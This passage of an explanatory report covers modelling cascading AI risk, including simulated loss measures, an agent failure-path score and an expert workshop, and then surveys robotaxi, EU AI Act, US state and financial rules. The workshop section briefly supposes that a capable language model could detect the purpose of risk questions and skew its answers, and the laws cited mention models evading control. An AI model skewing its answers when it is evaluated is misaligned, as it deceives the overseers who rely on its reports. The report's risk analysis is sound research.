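| Copula | All three | 11.8 | 30.6 | 63.1 |
| Markov chain | None | 39.6 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| Markov chain | Warehouse only | 40.4 | 127.6 | 165.6 |
| Markov chain | All three | 43.9 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

Banks use "value at risk" for the total exceeded in 5% of runs, and "expected shortfall" for the average of the worst 5%. In the copula version, using AI everywhere lowered the average total and the value at risk but raised the expected shortfall by a quarter. A manager who looked only at the first two measures would conclude that AI had made the business safer.

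In the Markov version, all three figures get worse. Whether AI lowers the average cost therefore depends on which of two reasonable ways of connecting the stages is used. Perrier's copula is also Gaussian, which means that losses at different stages become almost independent as they get more extreme. That is a poor fit for a cascade, where one stage's collapse brings down the next. All the inputs are hypothetical, so the simulation is evidence about the measures and not about AI in logistics.

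### A score for an agent's failure path

Some researchers have tried to get from a diagram of how an AI agent fails to a figure for residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, first trace an error through up to seven layers: physical equipment, sensors, data, computing, actions, surroundings and timing. They then calculate a score for that path:

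score = frequency × reachability × exploitability × severity × amplification ÷ K

Reachability is how exposed the path is, exploitability is how easy the path is to use, and amplification is how far the harm widens along it. K measures the safeguards by dividing the chance of a catastrophe without them by the chance with them, so safeguards that halve the chance have a K of 2 and halve the score. Karim and colleagues add a separate penalty for time spent in a damaged state that nobody can observe.

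The formula was tried on two simulated systems, each run 5,000 times. In the first, a false sensor reading delays a warehouse robot's decision until the robot can no longer stop safely. In the second, a corrupted record misleads a bank's AI agent that handles loan documents, and human review comes too late.

| | Warehouse robot | Banking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe within 0.75 seconds | 51% | 22% |
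| K | 1.53 | 1.34 |
| Score with default values | 2.56 million | 0.97 million |
| Score exceeded in 5% of runs | 6.77 million | 2.35 million |

Karim and colleagues warn that the scores, which don't measure dollars or injuries, are useful only for comparison. We learn little even from comparing the two systems. The robot's score is 2.65 times the banking agent's, and the severity and amplification values that the researchers assigned together account for a factor of 2.64. The other factors, including the safeguards, nearly cancel out.

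Comparisons within one system are more useful. When the researchers weakened one safeguard at a time, the robot's score rose most when response was slower or detection was poorer, and the banking agent's score rose most when detection was poorer. A developer could use these results to decide which safeguard to strengthen first, if the assumed failure rates are roughly right.

A 0.75-second window suits a braking robot but not loan processing. Over such a short time, the penalty for unobserved damage is negligible, although Karim and colleagues report that it dominates in a 12-hour medical example. The formula also treats the factors in its numerator as independent and covers one path at a time. It can't yet calculate the total risk of a cascade that spreads by several routes or through several agents with overlapping safeguards.

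### Who can check the estimates?

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop with 22 experts and add their own analysis. The team includes developers of the scenario, Bayesian network and banded methods, so much of their criticism concerns their own work. The paper focuses on catastrophic misuse of AI and some kinds of loss of control, but most of the disputes apply equally to a jammed city.

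Any model includes only some of the ways harm could occur, so several participants regarded current estimates of total risk as lower bounds. There is no agreed test for when a set of scenarios is large enough.

Adding detail to a risk model doesn't necessarily improve it. Participants worried that an elaborate model built on little data gives a false sense of accuracy. The number of possible dependencies also grows quickly, since five uncertain quantities form ten pairs and ten quantities form 45. Most current models treat the quantities as independent, although an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others.

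The participants also disagreed about whose judgement to trust. Few people know both AI and a field such as computer security well. Skilled general forecasters might partly make up for this shortage, but nobody has shown that they can judge such technical questions. Language models are cheap and plentiful, but using them to estimate the danger of language models is circular, and a capable model might detect the purpose of the questions and skew its answers.

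The hardest problem is validation. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but in the robotaxi example, a city would wait 3,200 years on average for one death at the middle estimate, and the company would have replaced its software long before then. Analysts can still test single steps, as in the blackout rehearsals. For cyberattacks, Jackson and colleagues suggest trials in which novices attempt a task with and without an AI model. Analysts can also vary each input to see whether the conclusion changes. If it doesn't, an error in that input matters less, but the model could still be wrong for other reasons.

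Estimates also go out of date. Participants generally wanted them updated whenever a new capability or a new type of attack appears or an assumption fails, because a yearly review could come too late. Someone has to keep a list of the assumptions and watch for changes, and participants doubted that the field has enough people to do so.

Some participants thought AI developers should build the basic models and outside experts should challenge them with independent information. An organisation that helps a developer build a model should not later audit it. Participants also discussed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which compares models from many research groups. They noted that governments have pressed the panel to be cautious in its estimates, and AI companies would have similar reasons to prefer low figures.

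### What a doubtful number is good for

These problems give sceptics a strong case against such numbers. A figure such as "1 in 3,200" looks like a measurement even when it was calculated from three guesses. The records may omit the worst events, as may the model the path that causes the next disaster. A manager who sees a small number may stop looking for risks that it leaves out.

A manager who refuses to estimate still has to make a decision, and the assumptions behind it stay hidden. If the manager writes down "5% to 50%" as the chance of a jam, a fire chief can object that 5% is absurd. Murray and colleagues add that someone can refute a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage, whereas a forecast of a "significant" rise is consistent with almost any outcome.

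Safeguards can also be ranked correctly when the estimate of total risk is far off. Suppose one measure halves the chance that a blackout jams the fleet, and another cuts the chance that a jam is fatal by a third. The first leaves half the risk and the second leaves two thirds, whether the starting figure is 1 in 21,000 or 1 in 470. The ranking holds as long as the estimates of both effects are right and neither measure increases the risk at another step. The total still matters for deciding whether either measure is worth its price.

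| Kind of estimate | What goes in | What comes out | Decision it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banded assessment | Judgements about many paths | Risk levels from 0 to 9 | Which risks to study first |
| Scenario chain | Expert ranges for each step and the harm | A range for one path's yearly harm | Which safeguard to buy, which step to measure next |
| Bayesian network | Probabilities for linked events, new evidence | Updated probabilities | When to review or pause a system |
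| Heavy-tailed loss model | Loss records or borrowed distributions | Average loss in the worst cases | How much money to hold in reserve, if the tail rests on real data |
| Agent path score | Assigned values, simulated safeguards | A score without units | Which safeguard on one path to strengthen |

A partial estimate can more easily show that a system breaks a safety limit than that it meets one. If a city limits the yearly chance of a death from a robotaxi jam to 1 in 1,000, the estimate in the example can't settle whether the fleet complies, because the limit lies inside the estimated range. If the limit is 1 in a million, the fleet fails even at the lowest plausible values. If it is 1 in 50, the one path in the example stays within the limit, but the estimate leaves out floods, fireworks and anything else that could jam the streets, so the total risk could still be too high.

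*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds that all five combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against outcomes they consider unacceptable. A city could likewise make the five-minute limit on blocked streets from the stress-test example a fixed rule, without first agreeing on the odds of a blackout. The company could then use its estimates to find the cheapest way to comply.

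## What do standards and laws require?

Most standards and laws on AI-enabled systems give each company duties for its own product. Very few require anyone to examine what happens when several companies' systems fail together. A limit on the combined effect, such as a city rule that no street may stay blocked for more than five minutes, means little unless someone is legally responsible for meeting it.

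### Car standards that go beyond broken parts

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers harm from malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a brake controller sending a wrong command. It does not cover a camera that works perfectly but cannot distinguish an unlit traffic light from a missing one.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers that camera. It deals with harm that occurs without a malfunction, because the design is inadequate for a situation or because people misuse the car in a foreseeable way. It sorts driving scenarios into four groups:

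| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Confirm that the car handles them | Improve the design until the risk is acceptable |
| Unknown | No action needed | Search for them and show that few remain |

To show that few unknown hazardous scenarios remain, the developer sets a target and tests against it. Suppose the target is at most one hazardous event in 100,000 hours of driving. By the same reasoning that gave 275 million miles for road deaths, the developer needs about 300,000 hours without such an event to be 95% confident of meeting it. Those hours can be driven on roads or in simulation, and the developer must keep watching for new hazards after release. The result applies to cars that meet hazards separately, so it is little help in predicting what 800 cars would do in the same blackout.

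ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance for AI components in cars. Developers have to argue that their training and test data cover the conditions the car will meet, and monitor whether this stays true. The document is a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement among experts than a full ISO standard.

UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe. Philip Koopman, who commented on the San Francisco blackout, led the drafting. The standard doesn't prescribe particular tests or set a pass mark. It gives developers long lists of topics to address, including maintenance and infrastructure, and requires an independent assessor. For unknown hazards, it relies partly on indicators that warn when an assumption in the safety case is false. For example, a robotaxi company that assumed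 its helpers would answer within a minute could track how often they take longer.

These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. California took a step toward making them binding in April 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, adopted new rules. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying for a commercial permit to describe a safety case that covers malfunctions, the safety of the intended function, AI, cybersecurity and operations. The safety case must follow "relevant standards and best practices", but the rule doesn't name them.

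California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a safety case. A company must report the average and maximum delay between a car and its remote helper, and explain how it tests its plans for incidents. But the description only "may include" how testing covers unknown unsafe scenarios, and the expected fleet size is also optional. A company could therefore describe a fast connection to its helpers without calculating how many cars they can help at once.

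Applicants must also drive 50,000 test miles in each phase before moving to the next, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). That is less than 0.02% of the 275 million miles, so nearly all the evidence about rare events has to come from the safety case.

### What the EU calls systemic risk

The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" only for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The risk must come from the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of a model's wide reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread through the products built on it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

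The legal meaning of systemic risk overlaps with the network meaning, but each covers cases the other does not. If an advanced model helps a terrorist make a biological weapon, the Act treats this as a systemic risk even though no network stops working. If a small triage model used by thousands of hospitals fails everywhere at once, a whole sector may stop, but the model probably falls below the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The Act's introductory text mentions a case that fits both meanings, a chain reaction that could affect an entire city.

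Developers of these models have had to assess and reduce such risks since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. They can use the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it must show that it complies in another way.

Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for others, and the code lists "compounding or cascading" effects among the features that can make a risk systemic. For each risk, they describe scenarios, model how these could lead to harm, and estimate how likely and severe the harm is.

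The code requires methods that are at least state of the art, although researchers have not agreed on what good risk modelling looks like. Developers may express their risk estimates as numbers, bands or words such as "moderate". This avoids false precision but makes it hard to compare two developers' estimates. Each developer must also decide in advance what level of risk it would accept, and give the EU's AI Office a report on the model.

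### High-risk systems under the AI Act

A separate part of the Act applies to AI systems used for sensitive purposes. Repeatedly throughout the system's life, the developer must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The duty covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate technical information.

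Two other provisions deal with interactions. A high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Monitoring after release must also cover, "where relevant", how the system interacts with other AI systems. Even so, a developer has little chance of finding a harmful interaction if its customers' other suppliers keep their designs secret.

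Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The Act does not require this assessment for AI that serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or electricity supply.

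A public hospital with three AI tools would have to assess the triage tool, because the Act lists emergency triage as high-risk. The scheduling and records tools might not qualify, so the assessment could miss the joint outage that causes the longest queue. Robodebt would probably have fallen outside the Act altogether, since the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people. The Act also leaves driverless cars mainly to the EU's vehicle-approval laws.

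The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines first. That is a sensible reason, but the delay leaves people affected by these systems without the protections for at least another 16 months.

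### Three state laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

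- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Most of the cascades in robotaxi fleets, benefit agencies and markets would not qualify as catastrophic risks under SB 53. If trading agents from several developers lawfully sold shares at the same moment, the losses could far exceed $1 billion, but none of the agents would have done anything the law lists. SB 53 also excludes harm caused by a model in combination with other software, unless the model materially contributed to it.

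As amended, New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 is similar but also requires large developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028.

All three laws impose duties on each developer for its own models. An audit could usefully reveal that a company has ignored its own safety plan, but auditing one company won't show how its model behaves alongside a rival's. Two developers could each pass an audit even though their models share the same weakness.

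### When a stopped robotaxi counts

The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services, began collecting detailed data on stopped cars in 2025. Under its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a stop counts as a "stoppage event" if it lasts longer than a set time and the car cannot proceed without help from a remote worker or someone at the scene.

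An event is timed from when the car stops, even if the stop was routine at first. If a car halts at a dark traffic light, asks for confirmation ten seconds later and gets an answer after another 140 seconds, the event has lasted 150 seconds. If it drives on without help after three minutes, the stop does not count as an event. Waymo objects that nobody can be certain in every case that the help was necessary unless an expert reviews each stop.

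Companies report the time, place and duration of each stop of two minutes or more, and whether the car blocked a transit vehicle, a fire station or an emergency crew. For stops of at least 30 seconds, they report fleet-wide figures such as the average and median time to clear a car.

These thresholds were a compromise. Waymo and two other companies wanted to report only cars that someone had to retrieve in person. San Francisco saw value in reporting every call for remote help, even though many calls would not indicate a problem. The city also wanted monthly reports, but the commission chose quarterly ones to limit the burden on companies. Under that schedule, companies do not have to report a stop on 1 January until 1 May.

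The DMV's 2026 rules add a second measure, "vehicle immobilization". Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the new rules leave the commission's robotaxi requirements unchanged, so companies have to report under both sets of rules.

| | Commission: stoppage event | DMV: vehicle immobilization |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | A stopped car that needs any outside help to proceed | A car stopped in an active travel lane that someone must retrieve or drive |
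| Shortest stop reported individually | Two minutes | No minimum |
| Reports | Quarterly | Monthly |
| Question about several cars at once | None | Yes, for one company's cars within 50 metres of each other |
| December 2025 blackout | 1,593 stops | About 64 cars at most, by Waymo's figures |

The last row applies the DMV's definition to the 62 cars that Waymo's staff or tow trucks retrieved and the two that emergency crews moved. Nearly all the other cars drove on by themselves, so a monthly report could show a citywide jam as a few dozen breakdowns. The definition is not entirely clear, because the DMV's report also lets a company answer that a remote helper's command moved the car. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) uses the blackout as an example of immobilization, although it states that the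 cars eventually completed their trips. It also states that the reports cover commercial fleets as well as test cars.

The question about several cars is an advance because it treats a cluster as a separate event. But cars stuck at intersections 100 metres apart would not count as a cluster, and neither would one car from each of two companies. Companies don't have to state in either set of reports how many requests were waiting for remote helpers, a number that would give an earlier warning.

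### New powers for emergencies

Other DMV rules address the problems that firefighters and dispatchers had during the blackout. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. When officials declare an area off limits, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*, the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026.

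The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, and a car stuck behind other stopped cars may be unable to carry it out. The rules also let officials use any common means of communication, so they don't guarantee the direct feed into Waymo's software that San Francisco's fire and emergency departments want.

The DMV can now also restrict a fleet's size, area, hours or operation in bad weather. Before 2026, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so after a series of blockages in August 2023, it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% fleet cut with Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The new power suits jams caused by too many cars in one area, because the DMV can limit how many operate there without finding a fault in any of them.

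The California Public Utilities Commission is also revising its rules. Its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, covers permits, operating areas, airports and cars built without controls for a human driver, but has no section on stoppages.

### Banks and the suppliers they share

Financial law extends furthest beyond the single company. British banks and insurers must identify their important services, set an impact tolerance for each, and show that they can stay within it during a severe but plausible disruption. They remain responsible for services that rely on outside suppliers.

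The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to test their systems, report major incidents and keep a register of their technology suppliers. Before contracting for an important service, a firm must consider whether it could replace the supplier and whether it already depends on that supplier too heavily. Supervisors can combine the registers to see which suppliers many firms share, which no firm could work out alone.

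EU authorities oversee the most critical suppliers directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, has 19 suppliers. It includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. A bank's AI tool may still depend on such a company through one of the listed cloud services.

Britain has a similar system in which the Treasury chooses the critical suppliers. These suppliers must test how they would cope with severe disruption and rehearse their response with firms that depend on them. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the government to bring major AI and cloud suppliers into the system and called for AI-specific stress tests. The Financial Conduct Authority had considered its existing rules sufficient for AI.

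Existing rules cover the loss of an AI supplier fairly well. They are less suited to a model that stays available but leads many firms to sell at once, because each firm's service is still running within its impact tolerance.

### Who must look across companies?

None of the AI or robotaxi rules described here requires anyone to assess a whole chain of failures, such as a power cut that stops two robotaxi fleets, overloads the phone network and delays ambulances. In California, each robotaxi company has to make a safety case for its own cars, and the DMV reviews each case separately. The Public Utilities Commission collects data on blocked streets as part of its job of protecting passengers, but says many of the consequences are matters for the DMV, federal agencies or local police. San Francisco bears much of the harm but does not issue the permits.

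The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires governments to assess how sectors that provide essential services, such as energy, transport and health, depend on one another. Operators that a government designates as critical must consider these dependencies too. The directive is not specific to AI, and a robotaxi company or model developer may not be designated. In finance, the Bank of England is legally responsible for monitoring risks to the whole system, which is why it could ask 50 firms to work through the same crisis, although they took part voluntarily.

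Companies have reasonable objections to a wider duty. In the California Public Utilities Commission proceeding, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association and Zoox, another robotaxi company, argued that the new data went beyond passenger safety and intruded on other regulators' work. The association and Waymo warned that the public could misread figures on routine stops and that reporting without a clear purpose would waste effort. A company also can't be expected to predict how a rival's cars will behave when it has no access to the rival's software.

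The commission replied that it needed broad data to learn which stops were dangerous, and that it could decide later what to publish. The blackout supports this argument, because the narrower count the companies had proposed would leave out most of the stops. It gives less support to reporting every call for help, since the few that matter could be lost among a huge number of harmless ones. Reporting the highest number of cars waiting at once and the longest wait would be more useful and take little extra work.

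These objections mainly apply to making each company assess everyone else. A public body could do the joint assessment if companies had to supply data and take part in exercises, with trade secrets protected. California could build on its Public Utilities Commission, which already oversees both PG&E, the electricity company whose substation burned, and the robotaxis that stopped when the power failed.
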